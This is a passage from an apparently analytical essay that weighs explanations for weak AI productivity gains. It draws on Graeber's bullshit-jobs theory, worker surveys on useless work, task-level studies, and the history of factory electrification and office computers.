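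The call-centre worker and the lawyer show that a job can be profitable and still be useless to society. Suppose two insurers share a market, and a telephone salesperson who costs $100,000 a year can win customers worth $150,000 a year in profit, all of them from the other insurer. If only one insurer hires a salesperson, it gains $50,000 and its rival loses $150,000. If both hire one, the customers they take from each other cancel out, and each is $100,000 worse off than if neither had hired anyone. An insurer that stopped alone would save $100,000 in wages but lose $150,000 in profit. Each is therefore acting sensibly, but together they spend $200,000 a year with no benefit to either. Graeber compared such jobs to armies, which countries need only because other countries have them.

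A firm can also profit from waste at its client's expense. Graeber heard from a man whose accountancy firm was handling compensation for a British bank that had sold its customers bad insurance. The bank paid the firm for each case. According to this man, the firm deliberately trained its staff badly so that they would make mistakes, cases would have to be redone, and the bank would extend the contract. The firm's accounts recorded the income from this as ordinary revenue.

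The worker's opinion of the job matters least to how AI affects productivity. A tool that speeds up a clerk lets the firm produce more even if the clerk finds the work dull, while a tool that speeds up the salespeople at two competing insurers leaves the market unchanged.

### What the theory predicts about AI

Suppose a manager with ten staff gets a tool that frees a fifth of their time. An owner would use the time to sell more, or cut the staff to eight. A manager whose standing depends on having ten people would keep all ten and fill the freed time, perhaps with longer reports or more meetings. In the formula from earlier, the tool frees many hours, but *v*, the value of the work that fills them, is close to zero. Staff numbers would stay the same and the accounts would show no gain. Executives in the winter survey reported almost no effect on employment, but they would have given the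 same answer about a tool that hardly worked.

Managers may also keep the tool out, as the executive in Simon's story did. Another of Graeber's correspondents was employed to copy requests for technical help from an inbox into a different form. Software used to do this, until a dispute among managers led to a new standard that made the software useless. In an office like that, people would use AI for little of the work it suits, and an outside observer would blame poor implementation. Low use of AI is therefore not evidence against Graeber unless we know who decided against using it, and why.

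A 2023 essay in Compact magazine makes a historical version of this point, arguing that much of what people call knowledge work is repetitive and that firms could have handed it to far simpler software long ago. If they turned down cheap automation for decades, a better tool may not change their minds. That would not apply to owners who spend their own money. In *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?*, the New York Times reporter Emma Goldberg describes a writer who drafted emails for the owner of a chocolate company at 50 cents a word until he replaced her with ChatGPT. One case proves little, but his decision fits the theory's prediction for owners, as the behavior of Simon's executive fits its prediction for managers.

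The prediction is very different if the jobs are useful and only some of the tasks are pointless. Suppose a lecturer works 40 hours a week, 20 on teaching and research and 20 on forms that nobody needs. An AI tool that halves the time the forms take frees 10 hours. If the lecturer spends them on teaching and research, useful work rises from 20 hours to 30, a gain of 50 percent. Here *v* is 2, because half the hours are worth nothing and a useful hour is therefore worth twice the average. If the freed time is split between teaching and forms as before, the gain is 25 percent. If the university responds by asking for twice as many forms, the gain is zero. AI can therefore raise useful work more in a job with many pointless tasks than in a job with few, and Graeber's theory does not by itself imply that the gains will be low.

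Graeber sometimes treated work that a machine could do as if it were pointless. Simon estimated that 80 percent of one bank's 60,000 staff were unnecessary, either because a program could do their jobs or because the jobs served a process with no purpose. Graeber described all 48,000 as doing nothing useful, or "nothing that couldn't easily be done by a machine". But processing a payment that the bank needs is useful work even if a program could do it, and automating it would save wages. Faster work would benefit no one only where the process has no purpose. Simon did not say how many of the 48,000 worked on such processes, and the likely gain from AI at such a bank depends on that number.

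It also depends on who controls the freed time. The woman in the care home would probably have spent hers at the piano, but her boss might have wanted her to fill out more forms. Brad Wang, an engineer in Goldberg's article, spent 15 months at Google on a project that his superiors continued although they knew it would never launch. As far as he could tell, its only use was to help them get promoted. He predicts that if AI automates such work, engineers will find more inventive ways to seek promotion. The economist David Autor expects companies to hire "A.I. babysitters" to check what the tools produce. Some of them would do necessary work, but those doing checks that a company could have avoided by fixing the tool would be what Graeber called duct tapers.

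*The Bullshit Job Singularity* (2026), an essay in Mindplex, likewise argues that AI may leave jobs in place and make them more pointless. But its opening example also fits the hopeful view that technology can free time for something better. In the late 1990s the writer worked for a newspaper and often had to drive to car dealerships, collect a printed article and a photograph, drive back, retype the article and scan the photograph. Email has since made the errand unnecessary.

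AI may also change how people see work that has not changed. Aaron Horwath (2026), in *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?*, reports that more and more of his fellow office professionals suspect that their work is pointless and perhaps always was. Horwath runs AI operations at a technology company and bases this on conversations with his peers, not a survey. If the mood is widespread, more people could call their jobs useless even though the jobs, and whatever they contribute, stay the same. Graeber tried to rule out this problem by assuming that workers are generally right about whether their jobs are useless.

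## Surveys of workers who call their jobs useless

Graeber's estimate that 37 to 40 percent of jobs are pointless came from two opinion polls, one British and one Dutch. Little information is available about the Dutch poll's methods. Academic researchers later found that smaller shares of workers in larger surveys considered their jobs pointless. Four surveys from 2015 produced figures of 37, 19, 8 and 5 percent.

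### Four surveys from 2015

The polling company YouGov surveyed working adults in Britain to check Graeber's claim after signs quoting his essay appeared along London commuters' routes. It asked whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world. Half said it was, 37 percent said it was not, and 13 percent were unsure. The trade site Workplace Insight put the sample at just over 900 workers.

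In *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019), the economists Dur and van Lent used International Social Survey Program data on more than 100,000 workers in 47 countries, collected in four rounds between 1989 and 2015. Workers said how far they agreed with the statement "My job is useful to society". Among the 27,000 workers in 37 countries surveyed in the 2015 round, 8 percent disagreed, 17 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, and about 75 percent agreed.

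*Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2021) uses data from the European Working Conditions Survey, which is conducted through interviews in people's homes. Respondents said how often they had "the feeling of doing useful work", from always to never. Soffia and colleagues counted a job as useless if the answer was "rarely" or "never", as it was for 4.8 percent of 29,784 employees in the European Union in 2015.

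Simon Walo, a sociologist at the University of Zurich, analysed a survey in which 1,811 Americans said how often their work gave them "the feeling of doing useful work" and "a feeling of making a positive impact on community and society". Nineteen percent answered "never" or "rarely", according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*.

| Source | Workers | What they judged | Answer counted as useless | Share |
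|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | about 900, Britain | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | It does not | 37% |
| Walo | 1,811, United States | How often the work feels useful and good for community and society | Never or rarely | 19% |
| Dur and van Lent | 27,000, 37 countries | Whether the job is useful to society | Disagree | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues | 29,784, European Union | How often the work feels useful | Never or rarely | 4.8% |

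### How the question changes the answer

Differences between countries explain little of this spread, because it is almost as wide within Britain. In 2015, the British figure was 37 percent in YouGov's poll and 10 percent in Dur and van Lent's data, while the European survey's figure for Britain and Ireland together was 5.6 percent.

The wording of the question matters more. Soffia and colleagues object that YouGov's standard, a meaningful contribution to the world, is so high that a job may be useful to customers, neighbours or family without meeting it. A hairdresser, for example, can be sure that customers want haircuts and still hesitate to call that a meaningful contribution to the world. In Love's article *Why do so many people think they are in a bullshit job?*, Robert Dur gives a similar reason for the gap between Walo's figure and Soffia's. He says Walo's respondents thought about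 their community and society, while Soffia's European respondents thought only about whether their work was useful.

The answers a survey offers also affect how many jobs it counts as useless. YouGov's respondents could say yes, no or not sure. Dur and van Lent's respondents could choose a middle position, and if half of the 17 percent who chose it had called their jobs useless instead, the useless share would have doubled to about 16 percent. The European survey counts a job as useful if the worker "sometimes" feels useful, even if most of the week feels useless.

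The clearest evidence comes from polls that asked the same people different questions. In YouGov's *Meaningful Jobs* (2025), 20 percent of 613 working Americans said their job was not making a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 3 percent answered "none of it" when asked how much of their job was meaningful. In another British poll, YouGov let workers choose between degrees of meaning. Twenty-six percent said their job lacked meaning, but only 9 percent called it "not meaningful at all".

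The gap was still there in 2024. YouGov (2024) repeated its original question with 5,889 British workers, and 33 percent said their job made no meaningful contribution. That year, researchers also asked 5,465 British workers how often they felt they were doing useful work. The Institute for the Future of Work's *What makes work meaningful?* (2026) reports that three-quarters felt they were, and that only 1 to 3 percent never had this feeling or similar ones. That leaves about a fifth who felt useful only some of the time.

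Graeber's definition requires that even the employee cannot justify the job. The European question comes closest to this, while YouGov's "no" includes many people who could easily justify their job. But the European figure may be too low, because Graeber also thought that people in pointless jobs feel obliged to pretend otherwise, and some may keep pretending to an interviewer in their home. A fair reading is that 5 to 10 percent of workers consider their whole job useless, and that many more have doubts. Replacing 40 percent with 5 percent in Graeber's calculation of how much work could stop lowers his answer from half of all work to about a fifth.

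He also claimed that the number of pointless jobs was growing fast, and the surveys do not show this:

- In the European survey, the share of employees who rarely or never felt useful fell from 7.2 percent in 2005 to 5.5 percent in 2010 and 4.8 percent in 2015.
- Dur and van Lent first reported 6 percent for 1989, 10 percent for 1997 and 6 percent for 2005. In their *Corrigendum* (2019), they explained that they had mistakenly counted people who gave no answer as agreeing that their job was useful. The correct figures for 1989 and 2005 were 12 and 10 percent. They still saw no clear trend, though the 2015 figure was the lowest of the four.
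- YouGov's British figure fell from 37 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2024. Its American figure was 24 percent in YouGov's *One quarter of Americans think their jobs are meaningless* (2015), four points higher than in 2025.

These surveys all began in 1989 or later, so they cannot show whether pointless work grew in the 1970s and 1980s, when Graeber thought managerial feudalism was taking hold.

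### Alienation as a rival explanation

Graeber took the feeling of uselessness as a sign that the work had no value. Soffia and colleagues think it usually comes from how employers treat people. They draw on Karl Marx's theory of alienation, which holds that people need to develop and use their abilities and that working under someone else's control prevents this. Soffia and colleagues add the philosopher Jon Elster's point that people also need others to recognise what they can do. Someone whose boss ignores their ideas and never comments on their work may come to feel useless, even though customers depend on the result.

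To test this, they compared answers about useful work with nearly 60 other features of people's jobs. Most had little connection with those answers. The strongest link was with whether the immediate boss respected the worker, followed by whether workers could apply their own ideas, whether the boss encouraged their development, and whether they had enough time to get the job done. The correlation with respect was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the answers, so there could be other causes.

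Soffia and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between bad management and feeling useless doesn't show which causes which, because each person answered only once. A bad boss may make useful work feel useless. But a manager who invents work to keep people busy probably won't listen to their ideas about it either, so Graeber's theory predicts the same correlation. Dur and van Lent compared the average quality of management in manufacturing across 14 countries with the share of manufacturing workers who called their job useless, and found no connection. Soffia and colleagues reply that a national average is a poor substitute for what people say about their own boss, and with only 14 countries they have a good case.

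The stronger evidence against Graeber concerns which workers feel useless. He thought that pointless jobs were common in finance, law, administration and marketing, and that cleaners and refuse collectors were plainly useful. These are some of the European results for 2015:

| Occupation | Rarely or never feel useful |
|---|---|
| Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport | 15.2% |
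| Assemblers | 11.8% |
| Refuse workers and similar | 9.7% |
| Cleaners and helpers | 8.1% |
| Sales workers | 7.7% |
| General and keyboard clerks | 2.8% |
| Business and administration professionals | 1.9% |
| Legal, social and cultural professionals | 1.3% |

Only the sales workers fit Graeber's prediction. The share in financial services as a whole was 4.9 percent, close to the average. Graeber had also blamed student debt for pushing graduates into pointless jobs, but among British workers under 30, 7.2 percent of graduates felt their jobs were useless, compared with 14.6 percent of non-graduates.

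In a 2025 YouGov survey of American workers, 64 percent of those who spent at least half their job on emails or meetings said their work made a meaningful contribution to the world, compared with 53 percent of those whose jobs involved neither. *Where Did the Bullshit Jobs Go?* (2022), an essay in the socialist journal Catalyst, draws on statistics from several rich countries and concludes that the feeling of having a useless job is most common in low-paid, insecure manual work. It proposes asking directly whether a job serves the common good, instead of relying on workers' opinions as Graeber did.

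### Walo's result and the limits of a statistical control

Walo reached a different result by comparing workers with equally routine jobs, equal freedom and equally good management. Among them, those in business and finance and those in sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless. The British Sociological Association reports that managers were 1.9 times as likely to do so and office assistants 1.6 times as likely. Of the occupations Graeber named, only law showed no significant effect.

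This does not necessarily contradict the European ranking, because Soffia and colleagues compared occupations without controlling for differences in management. Suppose that 16 percent of office workers with bad managers feel useless, and 4 percent of those with good ones. For manual workers, the figures are 10 and 2 percent. Suppose also that one in five office workers has a bad manager, while four in five manual workers do. Overall, 6.4 percent of office workers and 8.4 percent of manual workers would feel useless, even though an office worker is more likely to feel useless than a manual worker with the same kind of manager. The two studies also covered different countries and asked different questions, which may explain some of the disagreement.

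Dur and van Lent ranked occupations by the share of workers who called their job useless, without adjusting for working conditions. Near the top were finance managers, sales, marketing and public relations professionals, and sales and purchasing agents and brokers, all at more than 14 percent. Assemblers, machine operators and labourers were also near the top, at close to 14 percent, and economists were in the top 20. Dur and van Lent suggest that some of the finance and sales workers may suspect that their work harms people, and that manual work divided into tiny parts can look meaningless to the people doing it even when it isn't.

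Walo's control is good evidence against one form of the alienation account, in which finance and sales staff feel useless only because their jobs are duller, less free or worse managed. It cannot show that their work is useless, because they may feel that way for other reasons. A clerk deep inside a supply chain may have a considerate boss and plenty of freedom but never see what the work is for, and people in finance may have absorbed the public's low opinion of bankers.

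Walo's figures could be too low as well as too high. If managers who invent pointless work also give their staff little freedom, Walo's comparison of workers with equal freedom hides part of the effect of the pointless work.

Walo told PsyPost (2023) that the result supports Graeber's view that "certain types of work are in fact useless to society". But in the University of Zurich's account, he says that people feel their work is useless for many reasons, some of which may have nothing to do with whether it is useful. His data support the second, more cautious statement better.

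Salespeople and financiers usually earn money for their employers, whether or not their work benefits society. They may be doing competitive work, like the telephone salespeople at the two rival insurers. In Dur and van Lent's data, 11 percent of private-sector workers considered their jobs socially useless, compared with 3 percent of public-sector workers. A firm that speeds up competitive work with AI should still see higher sales. Walo's finding therefore does little to explain why most executives see no effect from AI at their own firms.

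### Pointless tasks

Surveys that ask about whole jobs don't count pointless tasks within useful ones, which Graeber thought were spreading. YouGov's 2025 poll gives a rough idea of how common such tasks are. Seventeen percent of workers considered all of their job meaningful, 36 percent most of it, 15 percent about half and 27 percent some of it. If "most" means three quarters and "some" means one quarter, the average worker finds about 40 percent of the job not meaningful, although only 3 percent of workers say none of it is meaningful. A task can be useful without being meaningful, so 40 percent overstates the share of work that is pointless, but it shows how much a count of pointless jobs can leave out.

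Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, studied tasks directly. They recruited 202 American workers online and asked them to rate tasks that they knew well, which produced 620 ratings of 171 tasks. For each task, workers said on a five-point scale how far they agreed that:

- the task feels pointless;
- nothing important would change if they stopped doing it;
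- it does not contribute to their organisation's goals;
- they would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field;
- they do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or for appearances.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the five into a single pointlessness score. They also asked workers how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do it completely. For each standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) increase in a task's pointlessness score, that desire was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought an AI would need less help from them with tasks they rated as more pointless.

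The calculation held the task and the occupation constant, so the 0.39 points come from comparing people who rated the same task differently. One person may see a form as a formality while another, at a different employer, knows who reads it. Temperament may also explain some of the difference, if people who are fed up with their work both call it pointless and want to be rid of it.

Ghia and colleagues warn that their score does not measure a task's objective value. Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents both scored high on pointlessness. But a bank earns money from loans, and an AI tool that processed applications faster could raise its output even if every clerk thought the task pointless. A nurse in the study rated interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful and recording vital signs as less meaningful, though other staff may rely on those records. The statement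 that nothing important would change comes closest to a removal test, which means stopping a piece of work and observing whether any downstream outcome gets worse, but a worker who agrees with the statement is only predicting the result.

Workers want AI to take over the tasks they find pointless, but the tasks AI is likely to affect may be different ones. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 202 workers and 171 tasks, and counted a task as highly exposed to AI if it was in the top quarter of an index based on AI patents. Workers associated the highly exposed tasks with more creativity, happiness and freedom than the others. They associated the less exposed tasks with personal contact and relationships.

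*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar change for whole occupations. By estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate were less satisfying and meaningful than others. By estimates from 2023, which include language models, this pattern had disappeared.

Neither result shows how people use AI in practice, because patents and expert estimates concern what AI could do. Still, they count against the idea that AI mostly speeds up the pointless part of office work. They also suggest that use may be low because AI is suited to tasks that staff enjoy and would rather keep. Staff may then choose not to use it, even if the tool and the training are good.

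### Why workers' opinions are weak evidence of economic value

Workers can overestimate or underestimate how useful their jobs are. The Europeans most likely to feel their work was useless were labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Customers pay for what those industries produce, and much of that production would stop without labourers, so these workers probably underestimate their contribution.

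Workers may also overestimate how useful their jobs are, and law may be an example. Dur and van Lent cite research by the economists Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, who found that jobs in finance and law impose costs on the rest of the economy. Finance managers are among the most likely to call their job useless, but European legal professionals are among the least likely. People have good reasons to think well of their work, and they see only part of its effects. An insurance salesperson meets customers who want insurance, but may never learn that most of them would have bought the same policy from a rival.

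Even if workers were always right about whether their jobs are useless, useless jobs would explain only part of the low gains from AI. Executives put the gain at about half a percent over three years. Assuming that people in useless jobs use AI as much as everyone else and that none of their gains count, if 37 percent of jobs were useless, the gain in the remaining jobs would be 0.5 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.8 percent. It would be 0.53 percent if 5 percent of jobs were useless, and only 1 percent if half were.

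The work explanation could still be right, because it also covers useful jobs in which workers spend the time their tools save on something of little value. Workers know what they did with that time, so they could probably give better evidence about it than about the value of their whole job. But the surveys about useless jobs did not cover it.

### Work that a machine could do

AI may itself change the answers to such surveys, because people may value their work less once a machine can do it. *Replaceable but Employed*, a July working paper by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), models workers who care about both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. For example, when a machine becomes able to write a hospital clerk's letters explaining treatments to patients, the letters help patients as much as before. But even if the hospital never buys the machine,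 the clerk now knows that patients could get their letters without the clerk's work.

In Gans's model, people who stop feeling that their work makes a difference can also lose their jobs. Suppose a hospital clerk accepts $26 an hour because of that feeling, but would want $30 without it. A machine can do the same work for $28, so the hospital keeps the clerk. Once the clerk learns what the machine can do and loses the feeling, the hospital would have to pay $30, which makes the machine cheaper even though it hasn't improved. If a contract fixes the clerk's pay at $26, the clerk keeps the job but works for less than the $30 they would now want.

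Gans concludes that companies that build such machines can profit by taking the meaning out of a job, because this makes human workers more expensive to employ. In an earlier summary of the paper, he pointed out that a developer might gain simply by demonstrating a machine in public before selling access to it.

This model is theoretical and does not show how large the effect is, but it could explain the mood that Horwath noticed among his fellow office professionals. If Gans is right, more people may agree that nothing important would change if they stopped doing a task, because a machine could take over, even if the number who feel they produce something useful stays the same. A rise in the share of "useless" jobs after 2022 would therefore be poor evidence that offices were creating more pointless work.

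An experiment in *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) supports the idea that beliefs about AI can affect how people feel about unchanged work. The researchers showed the same slogans for a public health campaign to 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands, but told some that a human had written them and others that an AI had. According to a summary published by Brookings, people found the task less meaningful and put in less effort when they thought the AI had done the creative work.

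The participants were judging slogans, not doing their own jobs. The experiment also concerned credit for finished work, while Gans's model concerns the possibility of replacement. If office workers react the same way, though, lower effort will use up some of the time that AI saves them. Their managers would see a smaller gain than the tool could deliver, and might blame the tool.

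## Factory electricity and office computers

People who expect AI to raise productivity later usually cite two precedents, electric motors in factories and computers in offices. Firms used both for years before productivity rose much. The economic historian Paul David argued in a 1990 article that factories gained little from electricity until they reorganised around it, and that offices had yet to do the same with computers. This is a form of the implementation explanation. If it also holds for AI, the gains will grow when firms change how they work.

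### From one motor to many

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

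Factories changed over in three stages:

1. From the 1880s, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. From the 1890s, some owners used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines.
3. Finally, they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but many waited until the 1920s.

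Electric drive helped factories more by improving their layout than by making power cheaper. Using electric motors to drive machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was at most about 3 percent of the cost of making goods, so the saving was less than 1 percent. With a motor on each machine, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, and cranes could carry materials through space that the shafts had blocked. Manufacturers who had switched to electric drive often reported 20 or 30 percent more output with the same floor space, machines and workers, according to a 1901 summary by Professor F. B. Crocker. Owners whose projects had failed were probably less keen to report them, so these may be the better cases.

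An office that uses AI to draft a letter and then leaves it in a manager's queue for three days resembles the textile mill. One step has become easier, but the work still moves in the old order.

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

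They give two main reasons for the delay. Owners would have lost money by scrapping steam-powered factories that still worked, and electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. The later surge also had causes besides electricity. The end of mass immigration made labour scarce, and hourly wages rose 50 to 70 percent faster than prices in a decade. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and fewer workers left. According to an online summary of David's 1990 article, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, he could link about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors on the factory floor.

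### Faster gains near cheap power

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (*Powering Up Productivity*, 2020) dispute that the delay was long. Using American records from 1890 to 1940, they compared counties within 70 kilometres of an early hydroelectric plant with counties farther away. Within each county, they also compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification with industries that had used little. If electricity raised productivity, the industries that used more power should have gained most over the others in counties near a plant, where electricity was cheap.

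They had begun to do so by 1900. By 1920, being near hydropower had given an industry at the 75th percentile of power use about 10 percent more productivity growth than one at the 25th. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long delay. They concluded that electricity raised productivity quickly where factories could get it cheaply, and that national figures rose slowly because most factories could not. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926, also finds large gains and cites finance and infrastructure as reasons many owners did not electrify.

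These results weaken the claim that reorganising takes a generation, but not the claim that it matters. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, power-intensive industries near hydropower had more equipment per worker, a different mix of skills and a wider range of occupations. The records are mostly ten years apart, so a gain described as rapid could still have taken several years.

### The Solow paradox

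In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American output per hour grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3 percent from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8 percent from 1988 to 1996. Since the slowdown began before most offices had computers, the puzzle was why computers had not reversed it.

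Part of the answer is that businesses had few computers at first. Economists estimate how much each type of equipment contributes to production in a year. By that measure, computers' share of the contribution from all business equipment rose from 0.56 percent in 1979 to 18.4 percent in 1992. But output per hour was still growing no faster by 1992.

David also thought that firms had used personal computers the way factories first used motors. They kept their mainframes and added personal computers, often merely as terminals, and began with the tasks that required the least change to the organisation. Productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey writes in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that output per hour rose by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

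National figures cannot show whether reorganisation caused the pickup, so economists turned to individual firms. Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared large American firms and found that computers added more to output where firms had also given staff more say in decisions and employed more skilled people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of AI in software development, makes a stronger claim in its summary of this research, stating that computer spending from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity "only alongside" such changes. The comparison of firms doesn't quite prove that, because firms chose whether to reorganise, and a well-run firm is more likely both to reorganise and to use its computers well.

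### The productivity J-curve

In David's account, the early gains are missing because firms have not yet achieved them. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that an accounting error makes the delay look worse. It concerns complementary investment, meaning the training, reorganisation and new procedures a firm needs before a new technology pays off. The error arises in three steps:

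1. A firm adopts a new technology and moves some staff from their ordinary work to training and redesigning procedures.
2. Ordinary output falls. The staff are building something of lasting value, but accountants treat their pay as a running cost and statisticians record no output from them.
3. The new procedures start to pay off and recorded output rises. Because nobody recorded the investment, the staff and equipment seem to have suddenly become more efficient.

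Take a firm of 100 people, each producing $100,000 of output a year. For two years, five of them redesign the firm's procedures around an AI tool. Suppose each year of their work creates an asset worth the $500,000 they would otherwise have produced. In the third year they return to their ordinary work, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 6 percent.

| Year | People on ordinary work | Recorded output | Unrecorded asset built | Full output | Recorded growth per hour | True growth per hour |
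|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0m | none | $10.0m | | |
| 1 | 95 | $9.5m | $0.5m | $10.0m | −5% | 0% |
| 2 | 95 | $9.5m | $0.5m | $10.0m | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | $10.6m | none | $10.6m | +11.6% | +6% |
| 4 | 100 | $10.6m | none | $10.6m | 0% | 0% |

Recorded growth is too low in year 1. In year 2 recorded output is still too low, but its growth is correct because the error is the same size as in year 1. In year 3 recorded growth is nearly twice the true figure because year 2 output was recorded too low. Total factor productivity, which also counts equipment, overstates the improvement in year 3 for another reason. Economists would attribute the whole 6 percent to greater efficiency, when part of it is the return on $1 million of earlier work.

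If the redesign fails, recorded output is also $9.5 million in years 1 and 2, then returns to $10 million. The accounts for those two years are the same as if the redesign had succeeded, but the firm has lost $1 million. They would also be the same if the five people had spent the two years writing procedures that nobody reads. A dip in productivity is therefore no evidence that a firm is building anything useful.

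For a single technology, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors express the error in total factor productivity growth as

true growth − measured growth = (*λ*/*z* − 1) × (*zI*/*Y*) × (*g<sub>I</sub>* − *g<sub>K</sub>*)

Here *z* is the price of a unit of the technology, and *λ* is what the unit is worth once the firm has done the training and reorganisation. The first bracket is therefore the unrecorded investment that goes with each dollar of recorded investment. *I* is the number of units bought and *Y* is recorded output, so the second bracket is the share of output spent on the technology. *g<sub>I</sub>* is the growth rate of investment, and *g<sub>K</sub>* is the growth rate of the capital stock.

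Suppose firms spend 1 percent of output on AI, and each dollar comes with two dollars of unrecorded spending on reorganisation. If AI spending grows by 50 percent a year and the stock of AI capital by 20 percent, measured growth is too low by 2 × 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.6 percentage points. Suppose that years later firms spend 3 percent of output on AI, but spending grows by only 5 percent a year while the stock grows by 15 percent. Measured growth is then too high by 0.6 percentage points. When spending and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still investing heavily.

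The unrecorded investment is hard to observe, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than the cost of its recorded assets, the difference may reflect training and procedures. In one earlier estimate, each dollar of computer equipment was associated with up to $11.80 of market value, with a wide margin of error. In a revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017, mostly because of software. They found the effect of AI "small but growing".

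The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly. Firms that buy many computers may be valuable for other reasons, and during a boom share prices may reflect hopes that never come true. Anyone who applied the method to AI companies today could mistake investors' enthusiasm for useful procedures.

### Objections to the delay story

The computer precedent is less encouraging than the electrical one. The productivity gains of the 1920s reached almost every manufacturing industry, but American gains after 1995 came mostly from a few industries, including retail, wholesale trade and computer manufacturing. Faster chips raise productivity at chip makers whether or not offices use computers well. Productivity growth also slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries (Syverson, *The Productivity J-Curve*, lecture slides, 2022).

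A gain can last after growth fades. In the example, growth returns to zero in year 4, but output stays 6 percent higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can also argue that official figures missed some of the later growth, about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017 according to their corrections. But American growth in output per hour fell from about 3 percent a year during the boom to 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, so most of the slowdown was probably real. The precedent supports a one-time gain in some industries after a long wait, which is less than many people expect from AI.

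A more serious problem is that people can use delay to excuse any disappointing result. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which offers firms a way to estimate their potential gains from AI, answers the question of where the returns are with "it is there, but delayed", and notes that the lag for a major technology can last 20 to 30 years. Low gains this year would then fit the theory as well as high ones. The precedents are also a biased sample, because people remember electricity and computers for having eventually succeeded and seldom cite technologies that never did.

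David himself claimed only that 1990 was too early to be disappointed in computers, and he warned that a productivity surge would not necessarily follow. Firms could also spend years on ways of working that they later had to abandon. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) similarly accepts that reorganisation costs may come before gains, but cautions that weak early results will not necessarily improve.

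AI also needs far less installation than electricity did. A factory owner had to buy motors and wiring, and often a new building, whereas an office can buy a subscription and use the computers it already has. The hydropower results strengthen this objection, because if the main obstacle to electricity was access to cheap power, a technology that almost any office can afford should have produced gains quickly in most places.

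One reply is that personal computers were also easy to install, yet offices took years to benefit because changing who does what takes longer than buying the tool. According to the summary of David's 1990 article, he argued in discussing computers that a steam-powered factory eventually wears out and its owner has to rebuild it, but a firm's files and procedures do not wear out. An office can therefore keep its old procedures indefinitely. If Graeber was right that managers want large staffs for status, they have a further reason to keep those procedures. This would explain why AI might be slow to bring gains despite being cheap, but it also implies that in some offices the gains may never arrive.

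Frey thinks AI creates checking work that earlier office technology largely avoided. Unlike a spreadsheet doing arithmetic, a language model can produce plausible errors, so someone with expertise has to check its work. He cites a court motion filed by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in which the opposing lawyers found citations that an AI had made up. Frey expects gains to remain limited until firms and regulators develop better ways to verify AI's work, such as audit trails and clear standards of care. Institutions can build such systems, so the limit is partly temporary, but any checking that remains necessary will permanently reduce the gains.

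### Evidence that would count against it

The delay story is testable if its supporters say what they expect and by when. Several findings would count against it:

- **Reorganised firms gain no more than others.** If firms that redesign their work around AI do no better than similar firms that only buy the tool, complementary investment is not the missing ingredient. A good test would have to assign the redesign at random. If redesign does help, it matters how. An office that gains by dropping reports nobody reads has confirmed part of the work explanation as well.
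- **Gains do not grow with experience.** Firms that have used AI for several years should do better than they did in their first year. There is some evidence for this in factories. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which firms that adopted industrial AI had disruptions at first, and most of them improved later. Factory systems may be a poor guide to writing tools in offices, where there is less machinery to disrupt.
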